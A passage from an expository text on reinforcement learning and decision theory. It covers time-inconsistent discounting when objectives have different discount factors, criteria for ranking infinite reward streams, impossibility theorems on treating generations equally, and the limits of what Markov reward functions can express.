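The ratio starts at the average of the two factors and rises towards 0.9, because the impatient person gives distant rewards almost no weight. If the planner goes back to equal weights at every step, it will abandon some of its plans. For example, it prefers 125 four steps away, which it values at 44.9, to 100 three steps away, which it values at 42.7. Three steps later, the 100 is immediate and the planner prefers it to the 125, which it now values at 87.5.

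*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) studies this problem using an agent with two aims of its own, play and work. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
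| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent repeats the calculation each day, it will always decide to play for one more day. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table, even though each of its aims is consistent on its own.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves the problem. He assumes that the individual and combined preferences all satisfy the expected utility axioms and his dynamic consistency axiom. He also assumes *Pareto indifference*, which means that the combined preferences must rank two options equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them. A theorem of John Harsanyi then implies that the combined utility is a constant plus a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with the same weights w₁ and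 w₂ in every situation.

Now compare two policies that the agent could follow after some action. Let g₁ and g₂ be the differences in their utility for the two individuals once the agent has taken the action. Before the action, each individual discounts their own difference, so the combined difference is

w₁γ₁g₁ + w₂γ₂g₂

But the combined preferences must also have a discount factor γ of their own, so the same difference must equal

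γ(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂)

If we choose the policies so that g₂ is 0 and g₁ isn't, γ must equal γ₁. If we choose them so that g₁ is 0 and g₂ isn't, γ must equal γ₂. This is a contradiction unless the two individuals have the same factor. The theorem also assumes that individuals may have any preferences that satisfy the axioms, that everyone's preferences count, and that there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

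Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on history. After each event, we multiply each individual's weight by their discount factor for that event. In the example, the weights start at 1 and 1, and after one step they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a day of work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work as planned. An agent would use the same calculation to update its beliefs about its chance of survival. If it thought at first that its chance of surviving each step was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, then after surviving one step it would weight these possibilities in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9.

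The rewards must also depend on history, not just on the current state and action. With a combined factor of 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3, but the reward for play falls from 0.5 at the first step to 0.28 at the second and 0.15 at the third. To keep track of the reward for play, the agent needs to remember only one number for each aim, not its whole history. The axioms don't determine the combined factor, so Pitis leaves the choice open. A different choice changes the rewards but not the ranking of plans that start from the same history.

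In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal offer the same solution for societies. They respond to work suggesting that a society's preferences will almost always be inconsistent unless one person dictates them, and argue that this work confuses consistency with stationarity and time invariance. Without a dictator, a society's preferences can't be stationary, but they can be consistent if they are allowed to change with the date.

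This consistency has a drawback, because the weights chosen at the start govern every later decision. In the example, the agent that works forever is carrying out the wishes it had on the first day. A society that did the same would give its first generation control over all later ones. Pitis considers this a strong case against relying on consistency alone for long-term plans, and suggests that an agent should gradually forget its old weights. At each step, the agent mixes the weights it inherited, with a share η, and the weights it would choose afresh, with a share 1 − η. It is fully consistent when η is 1, and chooses entirely new weights at every step when η is 0.

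He tests this on an agent that gradually comes to value playing once every ten steps. With η = 0.98, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. Under the agent's first-day preferences, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for playing once and working forever. With η = 0, the agent plays for the first five steps and then every tenth step, which is worth 2.635 by the same standard. The loss is very small when η is 0.98 because the first-day preferences already discount the distant future, when they no longer count.

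## What happens when the future has no end?

The agent that plays every tenth step forever can put a value on that plan because both of its discount factors are below 1. The Markov Reward Theorem doesn't guarantee such a value, because it covers lotteries over finite histories and allows a discount factor of 1. We therefore need a further rule to compare policies that never stop.

A constant γ below 1 keeps the discounted total of bounded rewards finite. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between -1 and 1, the rewards after step 100 change the total by less than 0.0003.

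With γ = 1, the total can be infinite, or it can fail to converge. For example, the running total of 1, −1, 1, −1, … keeps switching between 1 and 0.

### Comparing totals at every long horizon

Bowling and colleagues compare policies that run forever by their first n steps. An agent weakly prefers policy A to policy B if and only if there is some N such that, for every n ≥ N, it weakly prefers the first n steps of A to the first n steps of B. If the agent satisfies their five axioms, this means that A's expected n-step return is at least as high as B's for all sufficiently large n.

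The rule can compare policies with infinite totals. A reward of 100 followed by 1 at every step gives a higher running total at first than a reward of 2 at every step, but from step 99 onwards the constant 2 gives a total at least as high. The table shows the running totals for two harder pairs, with γ = 1.

| Rewards | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
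| 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the top pair, the lead changes at every step, so the agent weakly prefers neither stream. It isn't indifferent either, because indifference requires weak preference in both directions. Completeness therefore fails for endless streams, even though the agent can compare any two lotteries over finite histories. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rewards reproduce the agent's ranking of policies, including which pairs it leaves unranked.

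Discounting doesn't remove every gap. With γ = 0.5, the streams 1, 0, 3, 0, 3, … and 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, … both have a discounted total of exactly 2. But their running totals are 1, 1, 1.75, 1.75, … and 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.875, …, so the lead again changes at every step. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) uses a slightly more lenient rule called overtaking, which lets a stream fall behind as long as its shortfall tends to zero. Under this rule, the two discounted streams are equally good. The rule still can't rank the undiscounted pair, because each stream keeps falling behind by 1.

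In the bottom pair, the second stream is the first one delayed by a single 0. The first stream's running total is never behind and is ahead at every odd step, so the agent strictly prefers that stream. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones because γ is 1, but if we stop counting at an odd step, the delay has pushed one reward out of the count.

An agent with this preference is not indifferent about which outcome to delay. Suppose a fair coin decides between the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … and no rewards at all, and the agent must put a neutral event before one of these outcomes. If it delays the rewards, its expected totals are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, and so on. If it delays the outcome with no rewards, they are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, and so on, so it strictly prefers the second option. An agent can thus satisfy temporal γ-indifference with γ = 1 for all finite histories but violate it for endless ones.

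### Horizon continuity as a limit on the future

Pitis handles endless futures with an axiom called horizon continuity, under which switching to another policy after n steps makes less and less difference as n grows. A constant discount factor below 1 satisfies this axiom if rewards are bounded.

Suppose an agent can collect a prize of 10 at any step, and collecting it ends the task. With γ = 0.9, waiting n steps before collecting is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 0, the value of never collecting, as n grows. With γ = 1, collecting is worth 10 however long the agent waits, but never collecting is still worth 0. The agent with γ = 1 therefore violates horizon continuity, even though the n-step rule gives it a definite ranking of these plans.

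Pitis uses the axiom to prove that if an optimal policy exists, some stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, is also optimal. The proof takes an optimal policy and repeats its first step before following the rest. The result is still optimal, and it stays optimal if the first step is repeated any finite number of times. By horizon continuity, repeating the first step forever is also optimal.

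The prize example shows how this argument fails when γ is 1. Waiting any finite number of steps and then collecting is optimal, but repeating the wait forever earns nothing. Collecting at once is also optimal, and it is a stationary policy. If the prize grew slightly with every step of waiting, towards a limit of 11, no policy would be optimal, because the agent could always earn more by collecting later.

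### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

Average reward is a well-known criterion that doesn't require choosing a discount factor. A policy's average reward is the limit of its expected n-step total divided by n as n grows. Bowling and colleagues prove that if two policies have such averages and the averages differ, the policy with the higher average has the higher expected total for every large enough n. The n-step rule therefore agrees with average reward whenever the averages differ.

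Average reward does not depend on what happens in any finite number of steps. An agent that receives 1 at every step has an average of 1, and the average is still 1 if the agent also receives a million at the start or wastes its first million steps. Bowling and colleagues break ties between equal averages by bias, the total amount by which the rewards exceed their average. For 50, 1, 1, 1, …, the bias is 49. For 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the running excess over the average is 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, …, which has no limit, so the bias is undefined.

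A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that a decision process with finitely many states and actions always has such a policy. Suppose an agent can have 10 now and 1 at every later step, or nothing now and 2 at every later step. Waiting for the 2s is better when γ/(1 − γ) exceeds 10, which happens when γ is above about 0.909, so waiting is Blackwell optimal. If the immediate reward is 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold rises to about 0.999, but waiting is still Blackwell optimal. For any fixed discount factor below 1, a large enough immediate reward would make waiting the worse choice.

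Blackwell's result can fail when there are infinitely many options. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, describes a forest that each generation can harvest sustainably, for a utility of 0.25 forever. Alternatively, n generations can live on 0.1 each, the next n can fell the trees and have 1 each, and everyone afterwards gets 0. If we scale the discounted total so that 1 forever is worth 1, felling is worth

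0.1 + 0.9γⁿ − γ²ⁿ

This reaches 0.3025, more than 0.25, when γⁿ is 0.45. With γ = 0.99, the best n is about 79, and with γ = 0.999 it is about 798. A more patient planner waits longer but still destroys the forest. Yet for any fixed n, the value of felling falls towards 0 as γ approaches 1, so conservation beats each felling plan once γ is high enough. No plan is Blackwell optimal, because for every γ near 1 it is best to fell the forest at some date, and that date gets later as γ rises. Average reward and the n-step rule both rank conservation above felling, since every felling plan has a finite total.

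### Does the discount factor matter in a task that never ends?

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* against discounting in continuing tasks, which have no final step. Large programs use the same adjustable numbers for many states, so they can't choose the best action separately in each one. A change that helps in one state may do harm in another. One policy may then have a higher discounted value from state A, while a different policy has a higher value from state B. To say which policy is better overall, we have to weight the states.

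A natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. Let J be the weighted average of the discounted values and r̄ the average reward. The value of each state is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so

J = r̄ + γJ, and therefore J = r̄/(1 − γ)

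For example, an agent that alternates between rewards of 1 and 0 has discounted values of about 5.26 and 4.74 when γ is 0.9. Their average is 5, which is the average reward, 0.5, divided by 1 − 0.9. Changing γ multiplies J by the same number for every policy, so it never changes which policy is best, and the agent might as well maximise average reward.

This result arises because the weights don't depend on where the agent starts, so they leave out any reward it receives only once. An agent with γ = 0.5 that must choose now between the two options above values 10 followed by 1s at 11, and 0 followed by 2s at 2. It prefers the first option, although the long-run weights rank the second higher. The argument is persuasive for a designer who judges a program by its long-run performance, but it doesn't rule out an agent ranking its futures by their discounted totals from its current state.

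### What an agent can keep without discounting

Average reward ignores too much, and overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Jonsson studies a criterion between them, *average overtaking*, which averages one stream's lead over another across all horizons. In the top pair of streams in the table of running totals, the lead is 1, −1, 1, −1, …, which averages 0, so the two are equally good. In the bottom pair, the lead is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which averages 0.5, so the stream that starts with 1 is better.

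The next table compares the criteria. "Left" means that the stream on the left is better. The row for Blackwell's criterion shows which stream is better at every discount factor close enough to 1.

| Criterion | 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, … or 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 50, 1, 1, … or 1, 1, 1, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | No ranking | Left | Left |
| Average reward | Equal | Equal | Equal |
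| Average overtaking | Equal | Left | Left |
| Blackwell | Left | Left | Left |

Blackwell's criterion ranks the left stream higher in the first pair because its discounted total is larger by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1 but is positive for every γ below 1, so even slight impatience breaks the tie.

Jonsson derives average overtaking from three conditions on preferences between streams of expected rewards. *Monotonicity* requires that a stream be better overall if it is better at some step and no worse at any other. Under *translation invariance*, adding the same stream to two others never changes how they are ranked. Under the *compensation principle*, if u has a long-run average of ū, receiving ū first compensates the agent for receiving u one step late, so it is indifferent between u and the stream (ū, u).

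The proof uses a neat piece of algebra. Let σ be the stream of leads of u over v, so that its nth entry is the difference between their totals after n steps. Then

u − v = σ − (0, σ)

because subtracting each lead from the next recovers the differences between the rewards. By translation invariance, u is at least as good as v exactly when σ is at least as good as (0, σ). By the compensation principle, σ is exactly as good as (σ̄, σ), where σ̄ is the average lead. By monotonicity, that is at least as good as (0, σ) exactly when σ̄ is at least 0. If u and v have different long-run averages, the leads have no finite average, and Jonsson uses a short extra argument to show that the higher average wins.

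For streams that stationary policies generate in finite decision processes, these conditions imply a complete ranking, and an optimal stationary policy always exists. The ranking satisfies stationarity and treats any two steps equally, so an agent can have an optimal stationary policy without discounting. The framework compares only expected rewards, so it doesn't cover agents that dislike risk in the total.

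### Equal treatment against continuity

Difficulties arise when we ask for a ranking of all endless streams. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored what various axioms imply about impatience. According to Lauwers, Diamond credited the best-known result to Menahem Yaari. It states that no complete and transitive ranking of all streams of utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies these three conditions:

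- *Strong Pareto*: a stream that is better in some period and no worse in any other is better overall.
- *Finite anonymity*: swapping the utilities of two periods gives an equally good stream.
- *Continuity*: if streams at least as good as x come as close as we like to y in every period at once, then y is at least as good as x.

Finite anonymity requires indifference to any finite number of swaps, but not to infinitely many. The streams 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … both contain infinitely many 1s and 0s, so we can rearrange one into the other, but the second is better under strong Pareto. So indifference to every rearrangement would contradict strong Pareto, even without continuity.

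To see why the three conditions conflict, take two streams that are identical except that x starts with 1 and y starts with 0. Strong Pareto makes x better. Suppose both streams later contain the block 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0. Raising each entry of this block in y by 0.25 turns it into 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25. The altered y now contains the same numbers as x, with only five of them in a different order, so finite anonymity makes it as good as x. With a block of 1,000 evenly spaced entries, raising each by 0.001 would be enough. If both streams contain such blocks of every length, some streams as good as x are as close as we like to y. Continuity then makes y at least as good as x, which contradicts strong Pareto.

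This argument doesn't use completeness, so the conflict would remain even if we left some pairs unranked. As with the feast and the crumbs, however thinly we spread the changes to y, they add 1 in total, which is exactly the amount by which x is ahead of y.

If we measure the distance between streams by adding up their differences, the altered streams all stay at a distance of 1 from y, and the contradiction disappears. Jonsson defines continuity with a distance of this kind, and average overtaking satisfies it. If we instead count streams as close when they agree for a long initial stretch, continuity conflicts with finite anonymity. Finite anonymity makes a single 1 in period n as good as a single 1 in period 1. But as n grows, the streams with the later 1 approach a stream of 0s, so continuity would make the stream of 0s as good as the stream with a 1 in period 1.

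### Equal treatment without continuity

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that dropping continuity isn't enough if we want to measure every stream by a real number. If each period can have at least two levels of utility, no function that assigns a real number to every endless stream gives a ranking that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

We can see why by looking only at streams of 0s and 1s. Let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 in period n if qₙ is below r, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be x(r) with one of its 0s changed to 1. Strong Pareto requires W to be higher for y(r) than for x(r), so there is a gap between the two values.

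Now take a larger number s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so x(s) has every 1 that x(r) has and infinitely many more. One swap can move the extra 1 in y(r) to a period where x(s) also has a 1, so x(s) is better than y(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r. We would need a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1, and each gap would contain a different fraction. There are more real numbers than fractions, so W can't exist.

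This result affects anyone who extends expected utility to all endless streams. The four axioms would supply such a function W, so an agent that satisfies them must violate strong Pareto or finite anonymity. Under overtaking with γ = 1, the first axiom to fail in practice may be the one about break-even points. The agent prefers 2 forever to 50, 1, 1, …, which it prefers to 1 forever. If a gamble between 2 forever and 1 forever gives 2 forever a probability of 0.001, its expected total overtakes that of 50, 1, 1, … after 49,000 steps. The agent prefers the gamble at any positive probability of 2 forever and prefers 50, 1, 1, … at probability 0, so no probability makes it indifferent.

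An agent might rank all streams without assigning them numbers. Some complete rankings satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. We can prove that one exists by starting with the comparisons these conditions settle and extending them to all pairs using Szpilrajn's lemma. But the lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without giving a way to find them. Jonsson reports that William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that no explicitly defined ranking can satisfy both conditions and compare every pair of streams of 0s and 1s.

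Lauwers argues that a ranking nobody can describe is useless for deciding how to treat the future, and that we must therefore weaken completeness, anonymity or Pareto. Dropping completeness seems to do the least harm, at least for an agent that follows stationary policies in a finite decision process, since average overtaking ranks all the streams it can produce. But average overtaking can fail to rank less regular streams. Suppose an agent receives 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on. Its running average keeps moving between about one third and two thirds, so even average reward can't compare this stream with a constant reward of 0.5.

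### From impossibility to impatience

Koopmans admitted to an ethical preference for treating generations equally. As Lauwers recounts, he nevertheless defended discounting, partly because no utility function over all consumption paths could combine equal treatment with his other postulates. An agent must therefore give up at least one of these conditions, but this supports discounting only if the other conditions are more credible than equal treatment. Someone who gives every period equal weight can reject Koopmans's continuity postulate, and many decisions can be made without a utility function over all paths.

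Giving up equal treatment also doesn't force an agent to add up discounted utilities. *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, 2009) keeps stationarity, a weaker form of continuity and a numerical ranking of all bounded streams, but gives the present weight only when it is worse off than the future. In a simple version, a stream is worth the same as its remainder if the first period is at least as good as the remainder. Otherwise, its value is halfway between that of the first period and that of the remainder. For example, 0 followed by 1 forever is worth 0.5, while 1 followed by 0 forever is worth 0.

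The second value shows that a good first period adds nothing when the future is worse, which violates strong Pareto. The ranking also violates Koopmans's condition that trade-offs between the first two periods must not depend on what follows, a condition that Asheim and colleagues single out as the ethically questionable one. For the forest, their rule gives conservation a value of 0.25 and every felling plan a value of 0.

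## Which reasonable preferences violate the axiom?

Suppose someone is choosing restaurants for two evenings. On its own, a French dinner is worth 10 to her and a Mexican dinner is worth 9. Two French dinners in a row are worth only 12, because she is tired of rich sauces by the second, but French followed by Mexican is worth 19. So she prefers French by 1 on a single evening, but prefers Mexican by 7 after a French dinner. Adding a French dinner beforehand multiplies the difference in value by −7, while temporal γ-indifference allows only multipliers from 0 to 1.

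Changing the odds doesn't remove the violation. The axiom compares a lottery that delays a French dinner with one that delays a Mexican dinner, where the delay consists of having another French dinner first. Their expected utilities are (12 + 9γ)/(1 + γ) and (19 + 10γ)/(1 + γ), and the second is higher whatever γ is.

The diner also violates memorylessness, but she satisfies the four axioms of expected utility because she ranks lotteries by their expected values. She therefore satisfies Sequential Consistency. If she books French for Friday and Mexican for Saturday, then on Saturday she is still happy with the booking, and no trader can make money from her by offering to change it.

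A much milder taste for variety has the same effect. Suppose two French dinners are worth 19.5, so that she would eat French on both evenings. The first dinner then reduces the gap between French and no dinner from 10 to 9.5, leaves the gap between Mexican and no dinner at 9, and halves the gap between French and Mexican, so no single factor fits all three. On a single evening, she is indifferent between a Mexican dinner and a 0.9 chance of a French one. After a French dinner, the Mexican dinner brings her total to 19 and the gamble brings it to 18.55 on average, so she now prefers the Mexican dinner.

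### Habit, anticipation, memory and the shape of a life

Economists call this complementarity between times. As Pitis points out, Koopmans's independence conditions rule it out, and so do some models that describe each period by a single number.

Habit is a common way for preferences to violate memorylessness. After a year in a large flat, a small one is harder to bear. The year magnifies later differences in value between flats but leaves those between dinners unchanged. If it magnified every later difference in value, a multiplier above 1 could describe its effect, and memorylessness would hold.

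Anticipation violates the axiom only when it isn't proportional to value. Suppose someone applies a discount factor of 0.9 to a week's delay, but looking forward to a holiday worth 10 adds 1 to the week before it, and dreading an operation worth −10 takes 1 away. This anticipation is proportional to value, so her factor for the week is 1 instead of 0.9. Now suppose a concert and a tax refund are each worth 10, but she looks forward only to the concert. With a week's wait, the concert is worth 10 and the refund 9, and no discount factor can make two equal values unequal.

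Memory can also make a reasonable preference violate the axiom. Someone may consider ten quiet years, each worth 0, no better than an empty history, but consider the same ten years worth having after a journey that she remembers with pleasure.

Many people would also prefer a life that begins badly and ends well to one with the same years in the opposite order. The axiom seems to allow this, because factors can differ between events. But if good and bad years both have positive rewards and no factor exceeds 1, anyone who prefers bad then good must also prefer a long enough run of bad years to an equally long run of good ones. Someone who merely likes lives to improve would surely reject that. For example, let a bad year have a reward of 1 and a factor of 0.9, and a good year a reward of 2 and a factor of 0.4. Bad then good is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and good then bad is worth 2 + 0.4 × 1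 = 2.4, but four bad years are worth 3.44 and four good years only 3.25. A constant factor of 1.1 would favor bad then good without favoring long runs of bad years, but temporal γ-indifference excludes it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Computer scientists found preferences like the diner's by asking which tasks a designer can give an agent through rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward function makes exactly those policies optimal.

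In one of their examples, an agent has two states and two actions. The designer accepts the two policies that take a different action in each state and rejects the two that take the same action in both. No Markov reward can express this preference. If a reward made both acceptable policies optimal, both actions would have to be equally good in each state, because the two policies take different actions there. Every combination of actions would then be equally good, including the two that the designer rejects.

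Bowling and colleagues call this the entailment type of counterexample and trace it to temporal γ-indifference. They consider only one action in the first state, which isn't enough to show a contradiction, because that action might leave an existing preference unchanged. We need to consider both actions. The better choice in the second state is A after one action and B after the other, so one of the two actions must reverse the order, whichever of A and B is better on its own.

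A more familiar task of this type is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever that is. Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 sets of acceptable policies at random. In nearly every setting, rewards could express only some of the sets, and fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Because the sets were random, the experiment measures how restrictive Markov rewards are, not how often people want something that rewards can't express.

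Bowling and colleagues' other example, which they call the steady-state type, violates their assumption that we should compare policies by the histories they produce, but none of their axioms about histories. One action keeps the agent in the first state forever, so it never reaches the second. The designer accepts a policy that stays in the first state and would take the first action in the second state, and rejects one that also stays in the first state but would take the second action in the second state. Both policies produce the same history. Pitis's axiom on the irrelevance of unrealizable actions excludes this preference.

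One defense of such a preference is that we value a friend who would help in a crisis, even if no crisis comes. We usually value this because a crisis *might* come, and any chance of one would make the histories differ. If there is no chance of one, only a preference about the friend's character remains, and a ranking of histories leaves that out.

### Penalties on risk and limits on harm

Some goals depend on probabilities in a way that conflicts with expected utility itself. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that wants a high total reward but dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent ranks policies by the average total minus three times the variance.

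If the agent always chooses the 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the policy scores 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, so the policy scores 1. The agent therefore prefers the second policy, which requires it to remember the coin toss.

Bowling and colleagues attribute this to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and suggest repairing it by adding memory to the state. Memory lets the agent carry out its preferred policy, but the agent's ranking also violates independence, which memory can't repair. The agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1, so independence requires it to prefer a fair coin toss between 1 and 2 to a sure 1. It instead prefers the sure 1, even though the toss can't leave it worse off. This is a good reason to think the penalty describes reasonable caution poorly.

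An agent can dislike risk without violating independence. The agent in an earlier example, which ranked gambles by the expected square root of the total, violates only the timing axiom. Some agents that dislike risk violate neither axiom. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − 2⁻ˣ, where x is the total number of coins it collects. An event that yields one coin then has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, so two such events are worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which equals 1 − 2⁻². The agent prefers one coin for sure, worth 0.5, to a fair toss between two coins and none, worth 0.375.

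A limit on expected harm conflicts with both independence and continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses L or R twice and maximises its earnings while keeping its expected score on a second measure at or above 0. The following payoffs illustrate both conflicts, neither of which involves the fourth history, LR.

| History | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
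| RL | 4 | 0 |
| RR | 2 | 1 |

The agent prefers RL to LL, because LL breaks the limit. When each is mixed equally with RR, the mixture with RL earns 3 on average and has an expected safety score of 0.5, while the mixture with LL earns 6 and has a score of 0. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the agent prefers the one with LL, which violates independence. The agent also ranks RL above RR and RR above LL. A gamble between RL and LL ranks below RR if it gives LL any chance, because it then breaks the limit, and above RR otherwise. The agent is therefore never indifferent between such a gamble and RR, which violates continuity.

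Replacing the limit with a fixed weight on safety would satisfy the axioms, but no weight makes the agent prefer the equal mix of LL and RR that the designer wanted. If each unit of safety counts for 4, LL is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and RR is worth 2 + 4 = 6, so the agent is indifferent between mixing them and choosing LL every time. With a higher weight it always chooses RR, and with a lower weight it always chooses LL. The limit may still be undesirable, since an agent that obeys one may abandon its own plans, as the delivery robot did when it reached the traffic jam.

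### The case against treating every goal as a reward

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should stop assuming that every goal is well described as maximising reward. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward function assumes that the goal satisfies all five axioms, and should ask whether it does.

Their main example concerns completeness. Happiness and justice may be impossible to compare, and so may a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Completeness still requires a person to prefer one option or be indifferent. Indifference doesn't describe these cases, because someone who is indifferent between two careers should choose either one if it comes with an extra £10, whereas someone who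 can't compare them may still be unable to choose.

They also appeal to a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a million for sure to a gamble with a 0.10 chance of five million, a 0.89 chance of one million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 0.10 chance of five million to a 0.11 chance of one million. In each choice, the two options share a 0.89 chance of the same outcome, which is one million in the first choice and nothing in the second. By independence, the shared outcome shouldn't affect the choice, so a person who takes the sure million should also take the 0.11 chance of one million.

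Both examples are problems for expected utility in general, so even a reward that depends on the whole history can't accommodate them. The diner is a more specific problem for Markov rewards, and her preferences don't depend on unusual views about risk or comparability. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would keep rewards but want researchers to consider other ways to express goals too, including constraints, logical conditions and preferences themselves.

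The 2025 reply, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, calls the reward hypothesis settled, but only in a sense that does not affect their argument. Ávila Pires and colleagues add that even when a suitable reward function exists, people may struggle to find it. They cite Knox and colleagues' examination of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Under the most risk-averse of these functions, a driving policy would be acceptable even if it crashed at 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

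### When uncertainty ends, and what might have happened

Suppose a fair coin will decide whether someone receives a prize next year. We can toss it today and tell her the result, or toss it next year. Her chance of the prize is the same either way, and she can't act on the result. She may still want to know now, or prefer the suspense.

In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a theory of preferences about when uncertainty is resolved. In their theory, the agent maximises expected utility at each date, but the function that converts next year's value into today's value may be curved. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a prize. Next year, having the prize will be worth 16 and not having it will be worth 0. If a prospect with an expected value of x next year is worth x²/16 today, tossing the coin today gives her an equal chance of 16 and 0, which is worth 8. If the coin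 is tossed next year, the expected value next year is 8, which is worth only 4 today, so she prefers the early toss. If the function is 4√x instead, the early toss is still worth 8 but the late one is worth about 11.3, so she prefers to wait.

The proof from memorylessness required this function to be a straight line because it treated an event followed by a gamble as identical to a gamble between two histories that both begin with that event. Kreps and Porteus distinguish the two. A preference for early or late news therefore conflicts with describing prospects as lotteries over histories, a choice made before any axiom applies. A defender can reply that hearing the result is itself an event and may have its own reward.

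Pitis has a related objection to ranking histories (he calls them trajectories). A hiker crosses a slope in avalanche season and arrives safely. The outcome was good, but whether she decided well depends on how likely an avalanche was and what she would have done if one had started. The history contains neither, so Pitis ranks pairs of a state and a policy instead, although he admits that preferences between them are hard to observe.

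The theorems provide a partial answer, because they cover preferences over lotteries as well as histories, and the lottery for this walk includes the histories with an avalanche. But a lottery's value is the average of its histories' values, so a risk can matter only through the cases in which the harm occurs. That leaves out some ordinary concerns. A parent with one ticket and two children may be indifferent about which child goes, and still prefer tossing a coin to choosing one. This preference violates independence, because an average can't exceed both of the values it averages.

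Preferences between short histories can also reflect beliefs about what comes next, as with the robot clips of Marklund and Van Roy. If we elicit preferences over histories without making clear that nothing follows them, we may mistake the effect of such beliefs for a violation of an axiom.

### Writing the past into the event

The usual defence of the timing axiom, already given for the concert heard with a hangover, is that a second French dinner is a different event from the first. Each event can include the previous night's cuisine, so that a French dinner has a reward of 2 after another French dinner and 10 otherwise. A Mexican dinner has a reward of 9. With a discount factor of 1, two French dinners are worth 10 + 2 = 12 and French followed by Mexican is worth 10 + 9 = 19, as before.

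The axiom now holds too, if we put an event only before prospects that can follow it. After a French dinner, another French dinner is worth 2 and a Mexican one is worth 9, so the difference is −7. With the first dinner included, the totals are 12 and 19, and the difference is still −7, so the multiplier is 1. We got the puzzling −7 at the start because we compared the value of a first French dinner with the value of a second one.

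Remembering past events can require many states. If the diner's palate takes a week to recover and she chooses from ten cuisines each day, there are 10 million possible weeks to remember. A summary of the week is often enough. Some researchers use reward machines, which have a few internal states that change as events occur and determine which rewards apply. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an ordering of policies in a two-state environment that a reward machine can produce but a Markov reward can't.

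The stock that Ávila Pires and colleagues use is a summary of this kind, since it is a single running total. Suppose an agent should collect exactly three apples. Its stock starts at −3, each apple adds 1, and the reward is the reduction in the stock's distance from 0. The first three apples earn 1 each, and a fourth would earn −1. If the stock starts at −2 instead, the same agent stops at two apples. Their method also covers models of animals that eat to return to an ideal internal state, where the stock has one number for each need.

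They prove that a stock can turn one of their goals into ordinary rewards exactly when the goal is an expected utility and satisfies their version of the timing axiom for a fixed discount. According to earlier work by Marthe and colleagues, the standard methods without a stock can handle only linear and exponential functions of the total reward, at least in tasks that end and have no discounting. The cautious coin collector had an exponential utility, which is why it needed no memory.

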